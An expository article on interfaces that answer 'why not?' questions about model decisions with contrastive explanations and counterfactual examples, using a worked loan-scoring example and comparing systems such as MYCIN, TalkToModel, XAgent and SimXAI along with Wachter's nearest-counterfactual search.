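# Answering "why not?": interfaces that explain model decisions with contrastive answers and counterfactual examples

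## What these interfaces do and the terms they use

A contrastive explanation interface is a program that lets people ask, in ordinary language, why a model made one decision about them and not another. Banks, employers and public agencies use statistical models to sort applications, and applicants usually have no training in machine learning and never see the model. The interface takes a person's question, runs the model on altered versions of their case, and reports the result in a sentence or two.

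Suppose a lender's model turns down an applicant who earns £40,000 a year, owes £20,000 and has spent one year in the current job. The applicant types, "Why didn't I get the loan?" The interface replies that the application scored 6 points and needed 10 for approval. It adds that two years in the job would have raised the score to 10. The applicant then asks whether paying off half the debt would have been enough. The interface answers no, because the score would have risen only to 9.

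That short exchange involves five steps. The interface shows the decision with enough context for the applicant to ask about it. Software then interprets the question, in this case as a request to compare refusal with approval. A search looks for a changed application that the model would approve, and another component puts the result into words. Finally, the program answers the follow-up, a what-if question in which the applicant names a change and asks what the decision would be. Unlike the opening question, this requires no search. The program only needs to run the model again, provided it has kept track of which application the conversation concerns. Each step can fail separately. For example, the search may work correctly on a misread question, or careless wording may misrepresent a correct result.

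### The loan model

The model in this exchange is a classifier, meaning a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, here "approved" and "refused". The items of input it uses are its features. This one has three, and it combines them in a single sum, with income and debt counted in units of £10,000:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 4 × years in current job

A score of 10 or more brings approval.

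| Feature | The applicant's value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Income | £40,000 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Debt | £20,000 | −3 × 2 = −6 |
| Years in current job | 1 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Total | | 6 |

The applicant is 4 points short. Any one of three changes would bring the score to the threshold or just over it: an income of £60,000, a debt of about £6,600, or a second year in the job. These changes have much the same effect on the score but demand very different things of the applicant.

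The model here is small so that anyone can check the arithmetic by hand. Real models can be far larger. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that a modern system's internal state can consist of millions of interlocking variables and is extremely hard to convey to a layperson in a usable form.

### Fact, foil and counterfactual

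In the applicant's question, refusal is the fact, the outcome that occurred, and approval is the foil, the outcome the user asks about instead. Miller (2017) took both terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton and popularized them in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. His main finding was that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why P happened rather than Q, even when they leave Q unspoken.

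The foil determines what counts as a good answer. Miller uses the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" If the questioner expected her to leave it closed, "because she was hot" is a good answer. If the questioner expected her to turn on the air conditioning, the same reply does not answer the question, since being hot would explain either action. A contrastive answer explains why the fact occurred rather than the foil by citing a difference between the two. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) gives the example of a program that labels a picture as a crow. Beak, feathers and wings all support the label, but they do not explain why the label was not "magpie", because magpies have them too. The answer should instead cite the magpie's white colouring.

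A counterfactual is an altered version of the user's case that the model decides differently, such as the same applicant with two years in the job. Wachter and colleagues give explanations based on counterfactuals a fixed form: the model returned this outcome because certain variables had certain values, and if those variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed the same, it would have returned that other outcome. Because everything else must stay the same, the explanation does not cover an applicant who waits a year and by then also earns more or owes more. It also does not imply that time in a job makes anyone a safer borrower. It describes what the model's output depends on, and that dependence may be foolish. Wachter and colleagues illustrate this with a person who trusts someone more for being a Capricorn.

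A contrastive question can be answered without a counterfactual. The lender could tell the applicant that income and time in the job earned 12 points, debt subtracted 6, and approval requires 10. This explains why the lender refused the application rather than approving it, without describing an altered application. In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) treat contrastive explanations as a broader category than counterfactuals. Some contrastive explanations use counterfactuals, and others identify what in the case or the system rules out the alternative. An applicant who suspects that the lender has the wrong debt figure learns more from the points, while one who plans to reapply probably learns more from a counterfactual.

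Many authors nonetheless fail to distinguish foils from counterfactuals. Miller noted that some psychologists and philosophers call the foil "the counterfactual case", but he kept the terms apart because a foil is an imagined outcome and a counterfactual is an imagined change in the causes. In the loan case, approval is the foil, and many counterfactuals lead to it. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) considers why a vehicle drove down road A and calls the vehicle's not driving down road A a "counterfactual", although it is a foil. The confusion is understandable because, as *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) recounts, the finding that explanations are contrastive led many researchers to build counterfactual methods for "why not" and "how to be that" questions.

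Not every explanation contrasts what happened with an imagined outcome. Some compare two actual cases, as when the applicant asks why the lender refused their application but approved a colleague's, and Miller defines such questions separately. Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every why-question implies a foil. They hold that people also ask plain-fact questions, typically out of curiosity, and that these call for an unbroken chain of causes with no contrast. A refused applicant most likely hoped for approval, so it is sensible to assume by default that they want a contrastive answer. That assumption is weaker for a user who merely wonders how the scoring works.

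### From MYCIN to language-model agents

Programs have accepted "why not" questions for about half a century. MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised physicians on infectious diseases by applying several hundred if-then rules. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues revised from a 1977 paper, lists questions that physicians could type after a consultation, including "Why did you rule out streptococcus as a possibility for organism-1?" MYCIN replaced each word with a standard synonym from a dictionary of about 1,400 words, compared the result with some 50 patterns to classify the question, and passed it to a routine written for that type.

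To explain why MYCIN had not made a decision, the routine looked up what had stopped the relevant rules from firing. One rule, for instance, concludes that an organism is probably *Neisseria* if it stains gram-negative and has a round shape. A gram-negative rod fails the second condition, which explains why the program did not conclude *Neisseria*. The University of Texas' *Explanation*, a course page on MYCIN's general-purpose offshoot EMYCIN, describes the method as examining the rules that lead to the conclusion in question and reporting the first condition found to be false. These answers were contrastive but contained no counterfactual, and they were easy to produce because the rules could be read directly.

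*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by MYCIN's builders, concedes that the program had "no sense of dialogue", so users had to state every question in full without relying on earlier ones. MYCIN also misread what users wanted to know. The team found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user already knew and what had come before. Later researchers worked on these problems. Miller describes EDGE, a system by Alison Cawsey that planned an explanation piece by piece, kept a record of what the user seemed to know and allowed interruptions. Miller also describes a similar system by Moore and Paris that could recover when the user misunderstood. Both systems were for tutoring and advice, and neither explained a decision of its own. Cawsey's evaluation of EDGE rested on anecdotes from a small group of people.

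MYCIN could report which condition of a rule had failed, but a model that has learned its behaviour from data usually has no readable rules. Wachter and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't require looking inside the model. Anyone who can submit altered inputs and see the outputs can produce a counterfactual, so a lender need not publish its trade secrets. They also gave a formula for finding a close counterfactual. In their example, which was also about a loan, an applicant with an income of £30,000 a year would have succeeded on £45,000. They wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result from the same model. They wanted people to receive counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not the law required it.

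Miller's survey appeared in the same year, and Sokol and Flach (2018) soon drew on both lines of work in *Conversational Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions Through Class-contrastive Counterfactual Statements*. They generated statements from a public set of German credit records. For example, a declined applicant could be told that they would have been accepted with a skilled job instead of an unskilled one. Sokol and Flach proposed that people get such statements by typing in a chat window or talking to an off-the-shelf voice assistant, and they built a voice prototype called Glass-Box. Later chat systems such as TalkToModel handled a wider range of questions.

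In the newest systems, a large language model runs the conversation and calls separate explanation software. *SimXAI* (2026), a study of how to improve such agents, gives the specification of one of these tools, a function named explain_how_to_be_that. When a user asks how to change a case to get another prediction, the language model calls the function with the case, the desired outcome and the number of suggestions wanted. The function returns changes, such as an increase of 0.2 in some feature. For the loan applicant, the inputs would be the three figures and the word "approved", and the output might be one more year in the job. The language model thus takes over interpreting the question and wording the reply, while the function does the search. *SimXAI* also collects cases in which existing agents lost track of the dialogue, so the old problem with MYCIN is not entirely solved.

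### Why a dialogue

A lender could print one counterfactual at the foot of every refusal letter, but researchers expected a conversation to serve lay users better. Their first reason is that the writer of a fixed explanation has to guess the foil, the outcome the reader was expecting, whereas a user who can ask a question reveals it. Miller adds that the foil points to the part of the model the person does not understand, so the answer can be short. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, follow Lipton in making the same point from the explainer's side. The explainer only needs to find the difference between the two cases and does not need to know every cause of the outcome.

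The other argument comes from research on conversation. In a cooperative conversation, people say what is relevant and leave out what the listener already knows, a pattern the philosopher Paul Grice described in a set of maxims. Miller reports an experiment in which Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about a boy named George, charged with assault after a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to someone else. Participants gave different causes depending on whether they believed the listener already knew about George or about the circumstances. Unnecessary detail also does harm. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from the hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. When they added irrelevant facts about him, the predictions became less extreme in both cases, as though people gave less weight to his study hours. A letter listing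 every feature in a credit model risks the same effect.

Sokol and Flach argue that a dialogue lets users steer the explanation, instead of everyone getting "a one-size-fits-all template". They applied this approach even to decision trees, which reach a result through a series of yes-or-no tests and which many people regard as self-explanatory. In a big tree, the path to a decision is a long string of conditions, and listing them doesn't show which ones mattered.

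All of this was a prediction about users, since the experiments studied people explaining things to other people, and Sokol and Flach had not yet run their user studies when they published. The argument also supports interaction in general more strongly than chat. Miller states that an explanation can be social without being verbal, and that a person could ask by clicking on part of a picture and get a picture in reply.

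By 2026, many people were getting explanations mainly in conversations with language-model systems. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) argues that research has lagged behind this change and still mostly studies explanations as fixed objects that people look at and rate. In one of its scenarios, a composite drawn from earlier studies, a 72-year-old woman asks a health app what worried it. The app gives her accurate fatigue counts and blood-pressure averages, but she never raises the matter with her doctor. In another, a travel assistant tells a man that it chose a destination because he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. The reason is fluent and fits everything he said, but he can't tell whether it played any part in the recommendation. The loan applicant's explanation is easier to check, because anyone with access to the model can change one year to two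 and run it again.

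## Showing the decision and taking the user's question

An applicant needs to know what the decision was and which facts about them went into it to ask a useful question about it. The lender therefore has to show the decision and those facts first, then work out what the applicant is asking.

### What to show before any question

An interface has to show the decision, so the only question is how to word it. XAgent, a chatbot that Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert built and described in *From Black Boxes to Conversations* (2022), opens its sample conversation by repeating a person's profile and saying that "the income will be <=50K". This presents a guess as a fact, and "the model predicts" would be more honest. People also want to know what to do with an output. For *Questioning the AI* (2020), Liao, Gruen and Miller interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, who said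 that users most often asked how best to use an output and asked few technical questions. For a refused applicant, that probably means saying whether they can reapply or ask a person to review the decision.

Showing the inputs is useful because they may be wrong. Suppose the applicant has spent two years in the job but a clerk typed one, and the model would have approved the loan with the right figure. A line reading "Years in current job: 1", with a button beside it for reporting a mistake, would help this person more than any explanation of the refusal. One of Liao and colleagues' informants, who worked on a supply-chain tool, wanted users to be able to tell the system, "no, I need you to just understand that we're in Phase 2".

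Users often won't phrase such corrections as questions. *Natural Language Interaction with Explainable AI Models* (Akula, Todorovic and colleagues, 2019) sorts what people might type to a program that recognises actions in video into ten types. Three of them are objections, such as "I think the person is not sitting". An applicant who types "But I've been there two years" is also objecting, and a program designed only for questions can't process the objection.

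A list of inputs can also be too long or too revealing. XAgent's sample profile has 12 items, including race, sex and marital status. Some of Liao and colleagues' informants had to weigh explanation against trade secrets and legal worries, and an operator might well prefer not to show such a list. But a person whose race went into the calculation has a strong reason to see the list. Length is easier to handle, because the page can show a few items and link to the rest. The loan model has only three inputs, so the lender can show them all.

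Some systems have to collect the inputs first. A later web version of XAgent, which Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert describe in *XAgent*, asks for each value in turn, repeats the request until the answer is a number or one of the allowed categories, and then shows the prediction. This check catches a word typed where a number should be, but it would accept 12 years typed in place of 1. Collecting inputs also takes time, as Sokol and Flach found when Glass-Box took personal details by voice. A lender already has the application, so it only needs to display it.

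Showing the model's confidence is harder to justify. The argument for it is that people expect someone who is unsure to say so, and a bare refusal hides how close a case was. But informants repeatedly told Liao and colleagues that confidence scores did not help users decide anything. One called a 67% confidence score "a stupid and hard to use metric", because nobody talks that way. Another had watched users struggle to work out whether the score meant they could trust the output. These are designers' impressions, and the interviews did not test whether users decide better or worse when they see a score.

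In the loan example, an applicant who reads "You scored 6 and needed 10" learns how far they were from approval, but not how likely it is that the refusal was a mistake. The lender should not present the points as if they showed that likelihood, and doesn't need to give a percentage until somebody asks for one.

### Which outcome the user had in mind

When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, the interface can safely take approval as the foil, unless the applicant is comparing their case with someone else's.

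When there are more than two possible outcomes, the interface has to know which foil the user has in mind. Suppose the lender also offers a smaller loan to anyone who scores at least 7 but less than 10. The applicant, with 6 points, asks why the lender turned them down. If they wanted the full loan, they were 4 points short, and an income of £60,000 would have been enough. If they would have accepted the smaller one, they were 1 point short, and £45,000 would have been enough. Both answers are correct, but an applicant given the wrong one may give up on a smaller loan within reach, or earn £5,000 more expecting the full loan and get only the smaller one. Liao and colleagues point out that the software often has no access to the outcome a user expected.

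The interface can ask the user for the foil, which takes an extra turn but identifies it directly. It can also use the runner-up, the outcome that came closest to winning. That requires nothing from the user, but here it would always select the smaller loan, even for people who never considered one. Or the interface can try to infer the foil from the situation, as people do with one another.

How people work out what someone means by "why?" was largely unknown until *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (2026), in which the Stanford psychologists Besch and Gerstenberg tested 200 people on 15 short stories. In one set of stories, Sally opens a window and somebody asks why. The question could mean why Sally and not Frank, why she opened it instead of leaving it shut, or why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. One group of participants picked the meaning they thought the questioner intended. The other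 three groups never saw the question. One judged what was likely to happen next, before learning what Sally did. Another judged which alternative was closest to what she did, and the last judged what could have happened instead.

Judgments of what could have happened instead, which Besch and Gerstenberg call hindsight expectation, best matched the foils people chose. They accounted for 67% of the variation in foil choices across the stories' options, compared with 37% for closeness and 33% for what people had expected beforehand. One story illustrates why expectations before and after the event can differ. Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning works better than the window. Beforehand, Frank seems likely to act. Once readers know that Sally opened the window, they can infer that she wanted to cool the room too, and the question becomes why she didn't use the air conditioning.

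The study used a small set of stories about people's actions, not software, and participants chose from three foils that the researchers supplied. Written questions also lack the stress that would identify the foil in speech ("Why did *Sally* open the window?"). But the result gives some reason to doubt the runner-up rule, which relies on a kind of closeness inside the model, where the user can't see it. For a lender, what the applicant applied for is a better clue. The lender can use that as the foil and name it in the reply ("You asked for the full loan, and for that you needed 10 points"), so that an applicant who meant something else can say so.

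Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same stories to four language models, sampling each answer 50 times. Llama-3.1-70B matched the most popular human choice of foil in 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2 in 10, Mistral-7B in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B in 5. A model's judgments of what could have happened instead also did not reliably predict the foils it picked. The models had to answer with a single letter, with no room to work through the story, so the experiment may understate what they can do, and newer models may do better. Besch and Gerstenberg advise that chatbot users may need to state the foil explicitly. Most users won't know this, so the interface should ask for the foil or show which one it has assumed.

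### What people ask, and two replies to "why not"

Before their interviews, Liao and colleagues listed questions that existing explanation methods could answer and sorted them into nine categories. Some concern the whole system, covering its training data, output, performance and general logic. The others concern a single case: why, why not, what if, how to get a different result, and how to keep the same one. Informants first listed the questions their own users asked, then went through the categories on cards. Of the 170 user questions that came up, 124 fitted a category. Many of the remaining 46 were not specific to AI, and the others led to new entries, such as how the system changes over time and what a technical term means. The extended list is known as the XAI (explainable AI) question bank.

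"Why" and "why not" questions came up for every product and often ranked at the top. Informants reported that people asked these questions after something surprised them, which fits the idea that a foil is what the person had expected. The informants also complained that available methods answered "why" but not "why not". One designer had tried a popular method that lists the features behind a prediction. It could show that a pair of jeans would not sell because of its boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have made a difference.

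Questions about changing the outcome ranked much lower, and informants recalled only three from their users. This suggests that demand for counterfactuals is limited, though Liao and colleagues suspect it would grow if more products offered them. The evidence is also limited because the informants worked for one company, mostly on tools for professionals, and were speaking for their users. Someone who has just been refused a loan has more reason to ask what would change the result than an analyst reading a forecast.

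Builders now use the question bank as a checklist. XAgent recognises 73 questions from it. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) checked their chat system against the bank and found that TalkToModel could represent 30 of 31 core questions. SimXAI takes its functions from the bank, but the three systems do not give the same kind of answer to "why not".

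| What the applicant types | TalkToModel | XAgent | SimXAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did you refuse me? | Feature importances for refusal | Feature importances for refusal | Calls get_local_explanation |
| Why didn't you approve me? | Feature importances for approval | Counterfactuals | Calls explain_why_not |
| What would I have to change to get approval? | Counterfactuals | Counterfactuals | Calls explain_how_to_be_that |
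| What if my debt were £10,000? | Runs the model with that figure | Runs the model with that figure | Calls explain_what_if |
| How much could change without altering the result? | Summary of 100 counterfactuals | A rule that guarantees the result | Calls explain_how_to_still_be_this |

Feature importances are numbers that estimate how much each feature contributed to an output. In the loan model, they are each feature's points. TalkToModel answers "why not approved" by computing the importances for approval. With only two outcomes, this adds very little, because whatever counts towards approval counts equally against refusal, so the applicant gets the answer to "why did you refuse me?" with the signs reversed. With several outcomes, the lists for the foil and the fact can differ in other ways, but the user still has to compare them to see which features separated the two outcomes. TalkToModel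 does make this kind of comparison when the user asks why two *cases* came out differently.

XAgent answers with a counterfactual. When its sample user asks why the prediction was not an income above $50,000, XAgent replies that "Age is too low and Workclass is not suitable" and that the prediction would change if the person were 66.3 years old and ran an incorporated business. The user objects that this is hard and asks about changing only the occupation. Besides being impractical, the first reply gives reasons that depend on which counterfactual the program found. The program found one altered case that the model decides differently and presented its differences from the real case as the reasons. For the loan applicant, the same 4 missing points could be explained as "your income is too low", "your debt is too high" or "you haven't been in the job long enough".

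Liao and colleagues' guide to methods is closer to XAgent. It offers counterfactual methods for "why not" and lists importances for a single prediction only under "why". SimXAI keeps "why not" and "how to be that" as separate functions, which leaves room for both replies, but what explain_why_not returns depends on the explanation software behind it. The points cover every reason at once, so a lender's safest reply to "Why didn't you approve me?" is probably to give the points and the threshold together, then offer to look for a counterfactual.

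### Buttons and matched questions

A lender could avoid interpreting language altogether. Below the refusal, a web page could show buttons for "Why wasn't I approved?" and "What would change this?", and a form for trying different figures. Each button starts a fixed routine, so the system can't misread a question, and the applicant sees at once what they can ask. A menu of outcomes would also let the applicant specify the foil.

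With preset buttons, users have to recognise their own question in the designer's list. Slack and colleagues argue that point-and-click dashboards require people to know which explanation to run. In their user study, two questions that took several steps on a dashboard accounted for almost half of the mistakes healthcare workers made with the dashboard. The number of buttons also grows quickly if users can combine questions, as in "What if I paid off half the debt and stayed another year?" For a model with three inputs and two outcomes, though, buttons may be all that most applicants need. TalkToModel itself has buttons that put a sample question in the text box, for people who don't know where to start.

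XAgent lets people type questions freely, then matches each one to a fixed list of reference questions. It first replaces the names of features and outcomes with placeholders, so "How could I change only Occupation to get >50K?" becomes a question about some feature and some class. A language model then converts the sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small neural network uses those numbers to choose a reference question. If no reference question gets a probability of at least 0.5, XAgent prompts the user to rephrase.

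To train the network, Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-3 reword each reference question and kept the rewordings that human judges rated as similar. Merging questions that have the same answer left 52 types. The network picked the right type 72% of the time, and 85% of the time on a subset of questions that need an explanation method. When it was trained without the rewordings, accuracy fell to 55% and 67%. The test questions came from the same collection of rewordings, so accuracy could be lower on real users' phrasing. The first version also worked only if users typed feature names exactly as they appear in the data, so it would have failed if an applicant wrote "salary" for "income" or misspelled "debt".

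The web version of XAgent handles failure better. When it can't identify a question, it lists the five closest ones and lets the user choose, returning to buttons when they are most useful. When someone asks how "this feature" affects the prediction without naming a feature, it asks which one they mean.

### TalkToModel's query language

A list of question types cannot easily express a request that combines several operations. TalkToModel translates each request into a small programming language and runs the result. The language has operations for selecting cases, changing values, making predictions, ranking features and finding counterfactuals, which users can combine in one request. In an example from Slack and colleagues, a user asks which three features matter most for people over thirty-five, which becomes "filter age greater than 35 and topk 3". The researchers kept the language close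 to English because language models translated into it more accurately.

A grammar defines which translations are allowed by specifying the available operations, what each one needs and how they fit together. TalkToModel adapts the grammar to every new dataset. For the loan model, it would accept only income, debt and years in the job as feature names. Numbers come from the user's own sentence, whether written as digits or words, so the grammar can fill in the new amount for "What if my debt were £10,000?" but not for "What if I halved my debt?"

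A language model called T5 does the translation. Slack and colleagues wrote 687 sentence templates with gaps for feature names and values, each paired with its translation. Filling the gaps for a particular dataset gives 20,000 to 40,000 training examples, so whoever sets up the system needs to supply only the data and the model. They used guided decoding to keep T5's output within the grammar. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Guided decoding sets the probability to zero for any piece that the grammar forbids at that point. For example, if the translation so far is "filter", the next piece has to begin a feature name from the dataset. Every translation will therefore run, although it may still be wrong.

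People rarely repeat themselves in full, so TalkToModel's language also has two operations for handling words like "them" and "it". One, previous_filter, retrieves the last group of cases the user selected. If someone asks what the model predicts for applicants with debts above £20,000 and then asks, "How important is income for them?", the translation of the second question contains previous_filter, which retrieves the condition on debt. If the last filter was itself a previous_filter, the program follows the chain back until it reaches an actual condition. The other operation, previous_operation, retrieves the last thing the user asked the program to do, so "And for people under thirty?" repeats the same analysis on a new group.

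Slack and colleagues chose fixed operations over a learned memory of the conversation because they considered them more dependable. *Informing Design and Research Concerning Conversationally Explainable AI Systems* (2026) objects that the choice of what to support rests on developers' assumptions about how people talk. The Gothenburg study behind that objection collected 35 dialogues in which one person explained to another what a model had concluded about their personality from their taste in music. In some dialogues, the question assumed something false and the explainer pointed this out. Similarly, an applicant might ask why three years in the job counted for so little when the record shows only one. A system that translated this question correctly would still need to tell the applicant that the record shows one year. The human explainers also made mistakes. One told a participant that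 a low score came from disliking loud, energetic music, when the model had counted them as liking it.

### SimXAI's tool calls

SimXAI uses an off-the-shelf language model without the grammar, the templates or the special training. The language model has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and it receives written descriptions of what 11 functions do, need and return. One function returns the prediction of the model being explained for a case, and the other ten answer types of question from the question bank.

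When a message arrives, the language model determines whether it needs a function. If not, it replies from its own knowledge. Otherwise it chooses a function and fills in the required details from the message and the conversation so far. The program then checks the details. If any are missing, it searches the earlier conversation for them, and if they aren't there, it asks the user. It repeats this until it has everything. Then it calls the function and has the language model put the result into words.

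If the applicant opens with "Why not?", the question goes to explain_why_not, which requires a case and an expected outcome. SimXAI can proceed if the conversation has already established whose application it is and that the applicant wanted approval. If the expected outcome is unclear, it should ask for it. "What would I have to change?" goes to explain_how_to_be_that, where the desired outcome is optional. *SimXAI* specifies that without one, the function looks for changes that flip the current prediction. That is harmless with two outcomes. But in the version with a smaller loan, the function could return a change that gets the applicant only the smaller loan, and they wouldn't know that the program had chosen that outcome for them. Requiring a desired outcome whenever more than two are possible would fix this.

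The loop has two further gaps. It asks a clarifying question only when a detail is missing or invalid, so it accepts details that are valid but wrong. The first step also lets the language model skip the functions altogether. That is fine when the user says "thank you", but if it happened with "Why was I refused?", the reply would have no connection to the loan model, however convincing it sounded. An operator can guard against this by requiring a function call for any question about a decision.

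### What the accuracy figures measure

To test TalkToModel, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 requests for each of three datasets and had crowd workers reword each one eight times. After they removed poor rewordings, between 146 and about 200 remained per dataset. The best version of T5 produced exactly the right translation for 63.5% of requests about German credit records, 66.4% of those about reoffending and 76.8% of those about diabetes. For requests with a structure missing from the training examples, it did so only 44.6%, 24.1% and 51.2% of the time, respectively.

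Those results are now out of date. In *CoXQL*, Wang, Anikina and colleagues (2024) assembled 1,179 questions with translations, covering 31 operations for explaining language models. They had a model identify the main operation, showed it examples of that operation, and then checked its output against a template. With this method, Llama-3 70B translated 93.81% of the test questions exactly. All the models still failed on "Top 3 important features for id 3!", which requires several details at once.

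SimXAI's published accuracy is also high. It chose the right function for 86% of 462 separate questions, some of them from CoXQL. Its accuracy was 88% in short conversations, 92.5% in longer ones about sentiment and 96% in longer ones about heart rate. SimXAI's developers suggest that accuracy is higher in conversation because the context helps. That's possible, but the three conversational tests contain only 26, 40 and 31 questions, so a single mistake changes the result by 2.5 to 4 points. GPT-5.1 also wrote the longer conversations, some of them with access to SimXAI's function descriptions, which may have made the questions easier to classify.

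SimXAI's 86% to 96% and TalkToModel's 63.5% to 76.8% are not directly comparable because they measure different things. SimXAI's score counts only the choice of function, while TalkToModel's requires an exact match, with the right operation, feature and value, combined correctly. For example, if an applicant asks "What if my debt were £10,000?", the correct answer is that the score rises to 9 and the lender still refuses. A program that chose the what-if function but entered £1,000 would get a score of 11.7 and tell the applicant that the lender would approve. That would count as correct under SimXAI's measure but not under TalkToModel's. The tests also used different questions, and choosing among 11 functions is easier than composing a query from about two dozen operations. A fair comparison would run both systems on the same requests and check every detail of the call.

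The existing comparison replaced only the language-handling part of older systems with SimXAI and repeated conversations that had gone wrong. When a user received a prediction from XAgent and typed "Why?", it replied that it wasn't sure it had understood. InterroLang, a relative of TalkToModel built for explaining models that process text, treated "How to change the instance to get a different prediction?" as outside its expertise. SimXAI answered both questions. Its developers selected these cases to illustrate failures, so they don't show how common such failures are. Slack and colleagues counted only six requests that TalkToModel failed to resolve among more than 1,000 in their user study, while people in SimXAI's study answered more questions correctly after the replacement.

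TalkToModel's failure in this set is more worrying because it still produced an answer. A user exploring a diabetes prediction asked what would happen if the patient's glucose were 50, and TalkToModel replied that diabetes was still unlikely. The user then asked, "What if it was 105?", meaning glucose, but TalkToModel kept glucose at 50, set the patient's body mass index to 105, and predicted diabetes. With SimXAI in place, the program set glucose to 105 and the prediction stayed at no diabetes. A check for plausible values would have prevented the mistake, because almost nobody has a body mass index of 105. Guided decoding could not have, since body mass index is a real feature and 105 came from the user's sentence.

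The loan applicant could meet the same error. They ask about a debt of £10,000, learn that the lender would still refuse, and type, "What if it were £5,000?" The correct score is 8 − 1.5 + 4 = 10.5, which is enough for approval. If the program takes "it" to mean income and keeps the debt at £10,000, the score is 1 − 3 + 4 = 2, and the applicant is refused again. After the first refusal, the second would not look suspicious. TalkToModel listed the values it had used, so its user could have noticed the mistake with body mass index. If the lender's reply likewise begins "With an income of £5,000 and a debt of £10,000", the applicant can see the mistake and correct it.

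## Finding the nearest case with a different outcome

Once the interface has a foil, here approval, a program has to find a changed application that the model would approve. There are endlessly many of these, since an income of £60,000 would be enough and so would £600,000. Most search methods therefore look for the counterfactual nearest to the user's real case, because a small change is thought to be easier to understand and make. The program needs an exact definition of "nearest", and different definitions can give the same applicant different answers.

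### Wachter's objective

Wachter and colleagues look for the altered case x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| x | The user's real case | £40,000 income, £20,000 debt, 1 year in the job |
| x′ | A candidate counterfactual | The same, with 2 years in the job |
| f(x′) | The model's output for the candidate | Its score, 10 points |
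| y′ | The output the user wanted | 10 points |
| d(x, x′) | The distance between the two cases | 0.5, as worked out below |
| λ (lambda) | How heavily a missed target counts against distance | A number the program raises in steps |

The first part is a penalty for missing the target. The unchanged application scores 6, so its penalty is 16λ, while a candidate that scores exactly 10 has no penalty. The second part is the distance, which adds up the changes in the features after dividing each by that feature's typical spread:

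d(x, x′) = |change in income| ÷ spread of income + |change in debt| ÷ spread of debt + |change in years| ÷ spread of years

The vertical bars mean that a fall counts the same as a rise. The division is necessary because pounds and years can't be added directly. It also makes a change count for less when people commonly differ by that much.

Wachter and colleagues measure the spread with the median absolute deviation. Suppose five past applicants had been in their jobs for 1, 2, 4, 6 and 15 years. The median, or middle value, is 4. The applicants are 3, 2, 0, 2 and 11 years away from it, and the median of those gaps is 2, so the median absolute deviation is 2 years. It would still be 2 if the last applicant had stayed for 40 years, whereas one extreme value can inflate the standard deviation.

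The program needs λ because the distance is smallest when nothing changes. With the spreads used in the next section and λ at 0.01, the minimum is to leave the application unchanged, and the score stays at 6. With λ at 0.1, the minimum is about 10 more months in the job, which gives a score of 9.4. With λ at 1, the score is 9.94. Wachter and colleagues solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target.

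In this example the score approaches 10 but never reaches it, because near the target a further improvement reduces the penalty by less than it increases the distance. A lender with a firm threshold would still refuse an application that scores 9.94. The lender can avoid this by setting the target slightly above 10, then running the model on the result to check that it reaches the threshold.

The method doesn't guarantee the nearest case. With a complicated model, the program can stop at an answer that no small adjustment improves, even though a better one exists. Wachter and colleagues therefore start the search from several random points and keep the best result. They suggest that the other results could serve as alternatives for the user.

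### How the measure affects the answer

Suppose the typical spreads are £10,000 for income, £10,000 for debt and 2 years for time in the job. The table gives the distance for each of the three single changes that reach 10 points, and for one real applicant whom the lender approved. The last column repeats the calculation with a spread of 6 months for time in the job, which might be right for a lender whose applicants have mostly just started work.

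| Changed application | Score | Features changed | Distance, job spread 2 years | Distance, job spread 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years in the job | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Debt of about £6,667 | 10 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Income of £60,000 | 10 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Past applicant: £45,000, £15,000, 2 years | 12.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

With a spread of 2 years, another year in the job is easily the nearest change, but with a spread of 6 months, the nearest change is paying off debt. The applicant, the model and the threshold are the same in both columns, so the lender shouldn't tell anyone that time in the job was "the main reason" just because it came out nearest.

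Adding up the changes is also why the nearest counterfactual alters a single feature. With the first set of spreads, each unit of distance adds 8 points if the change is to time in the job, 3 if it is to debt and 2 if it is to income, so the nearest counterfactual changes only time in the job. If the formula squared each change before adding, small changes would add very little distance, and the nearest counterfactual would change all three features. The applicant would need to earn about £1,040 more, owe about £1,560 less and stay in the job 10 more months. Wachter and colleagues recommend the plain sum because people find a change to one or two features easier to follow.

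A careless distance measure can give impossible answers, as in a test on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year results from their earlier grades, admission test score and race. The aim was to find changes that would give each student an average prediction. When the distance used squared changes without dividing by each feature's spread, the answers included earlier grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6 for students whose real averages were 2.7 and 3.7. Grades vary over a much narrower range than test scores, so even an absurd change in grades counted as small. With the recommended distance, the grades stayed the same and only the test score and, for Black students, race changed.

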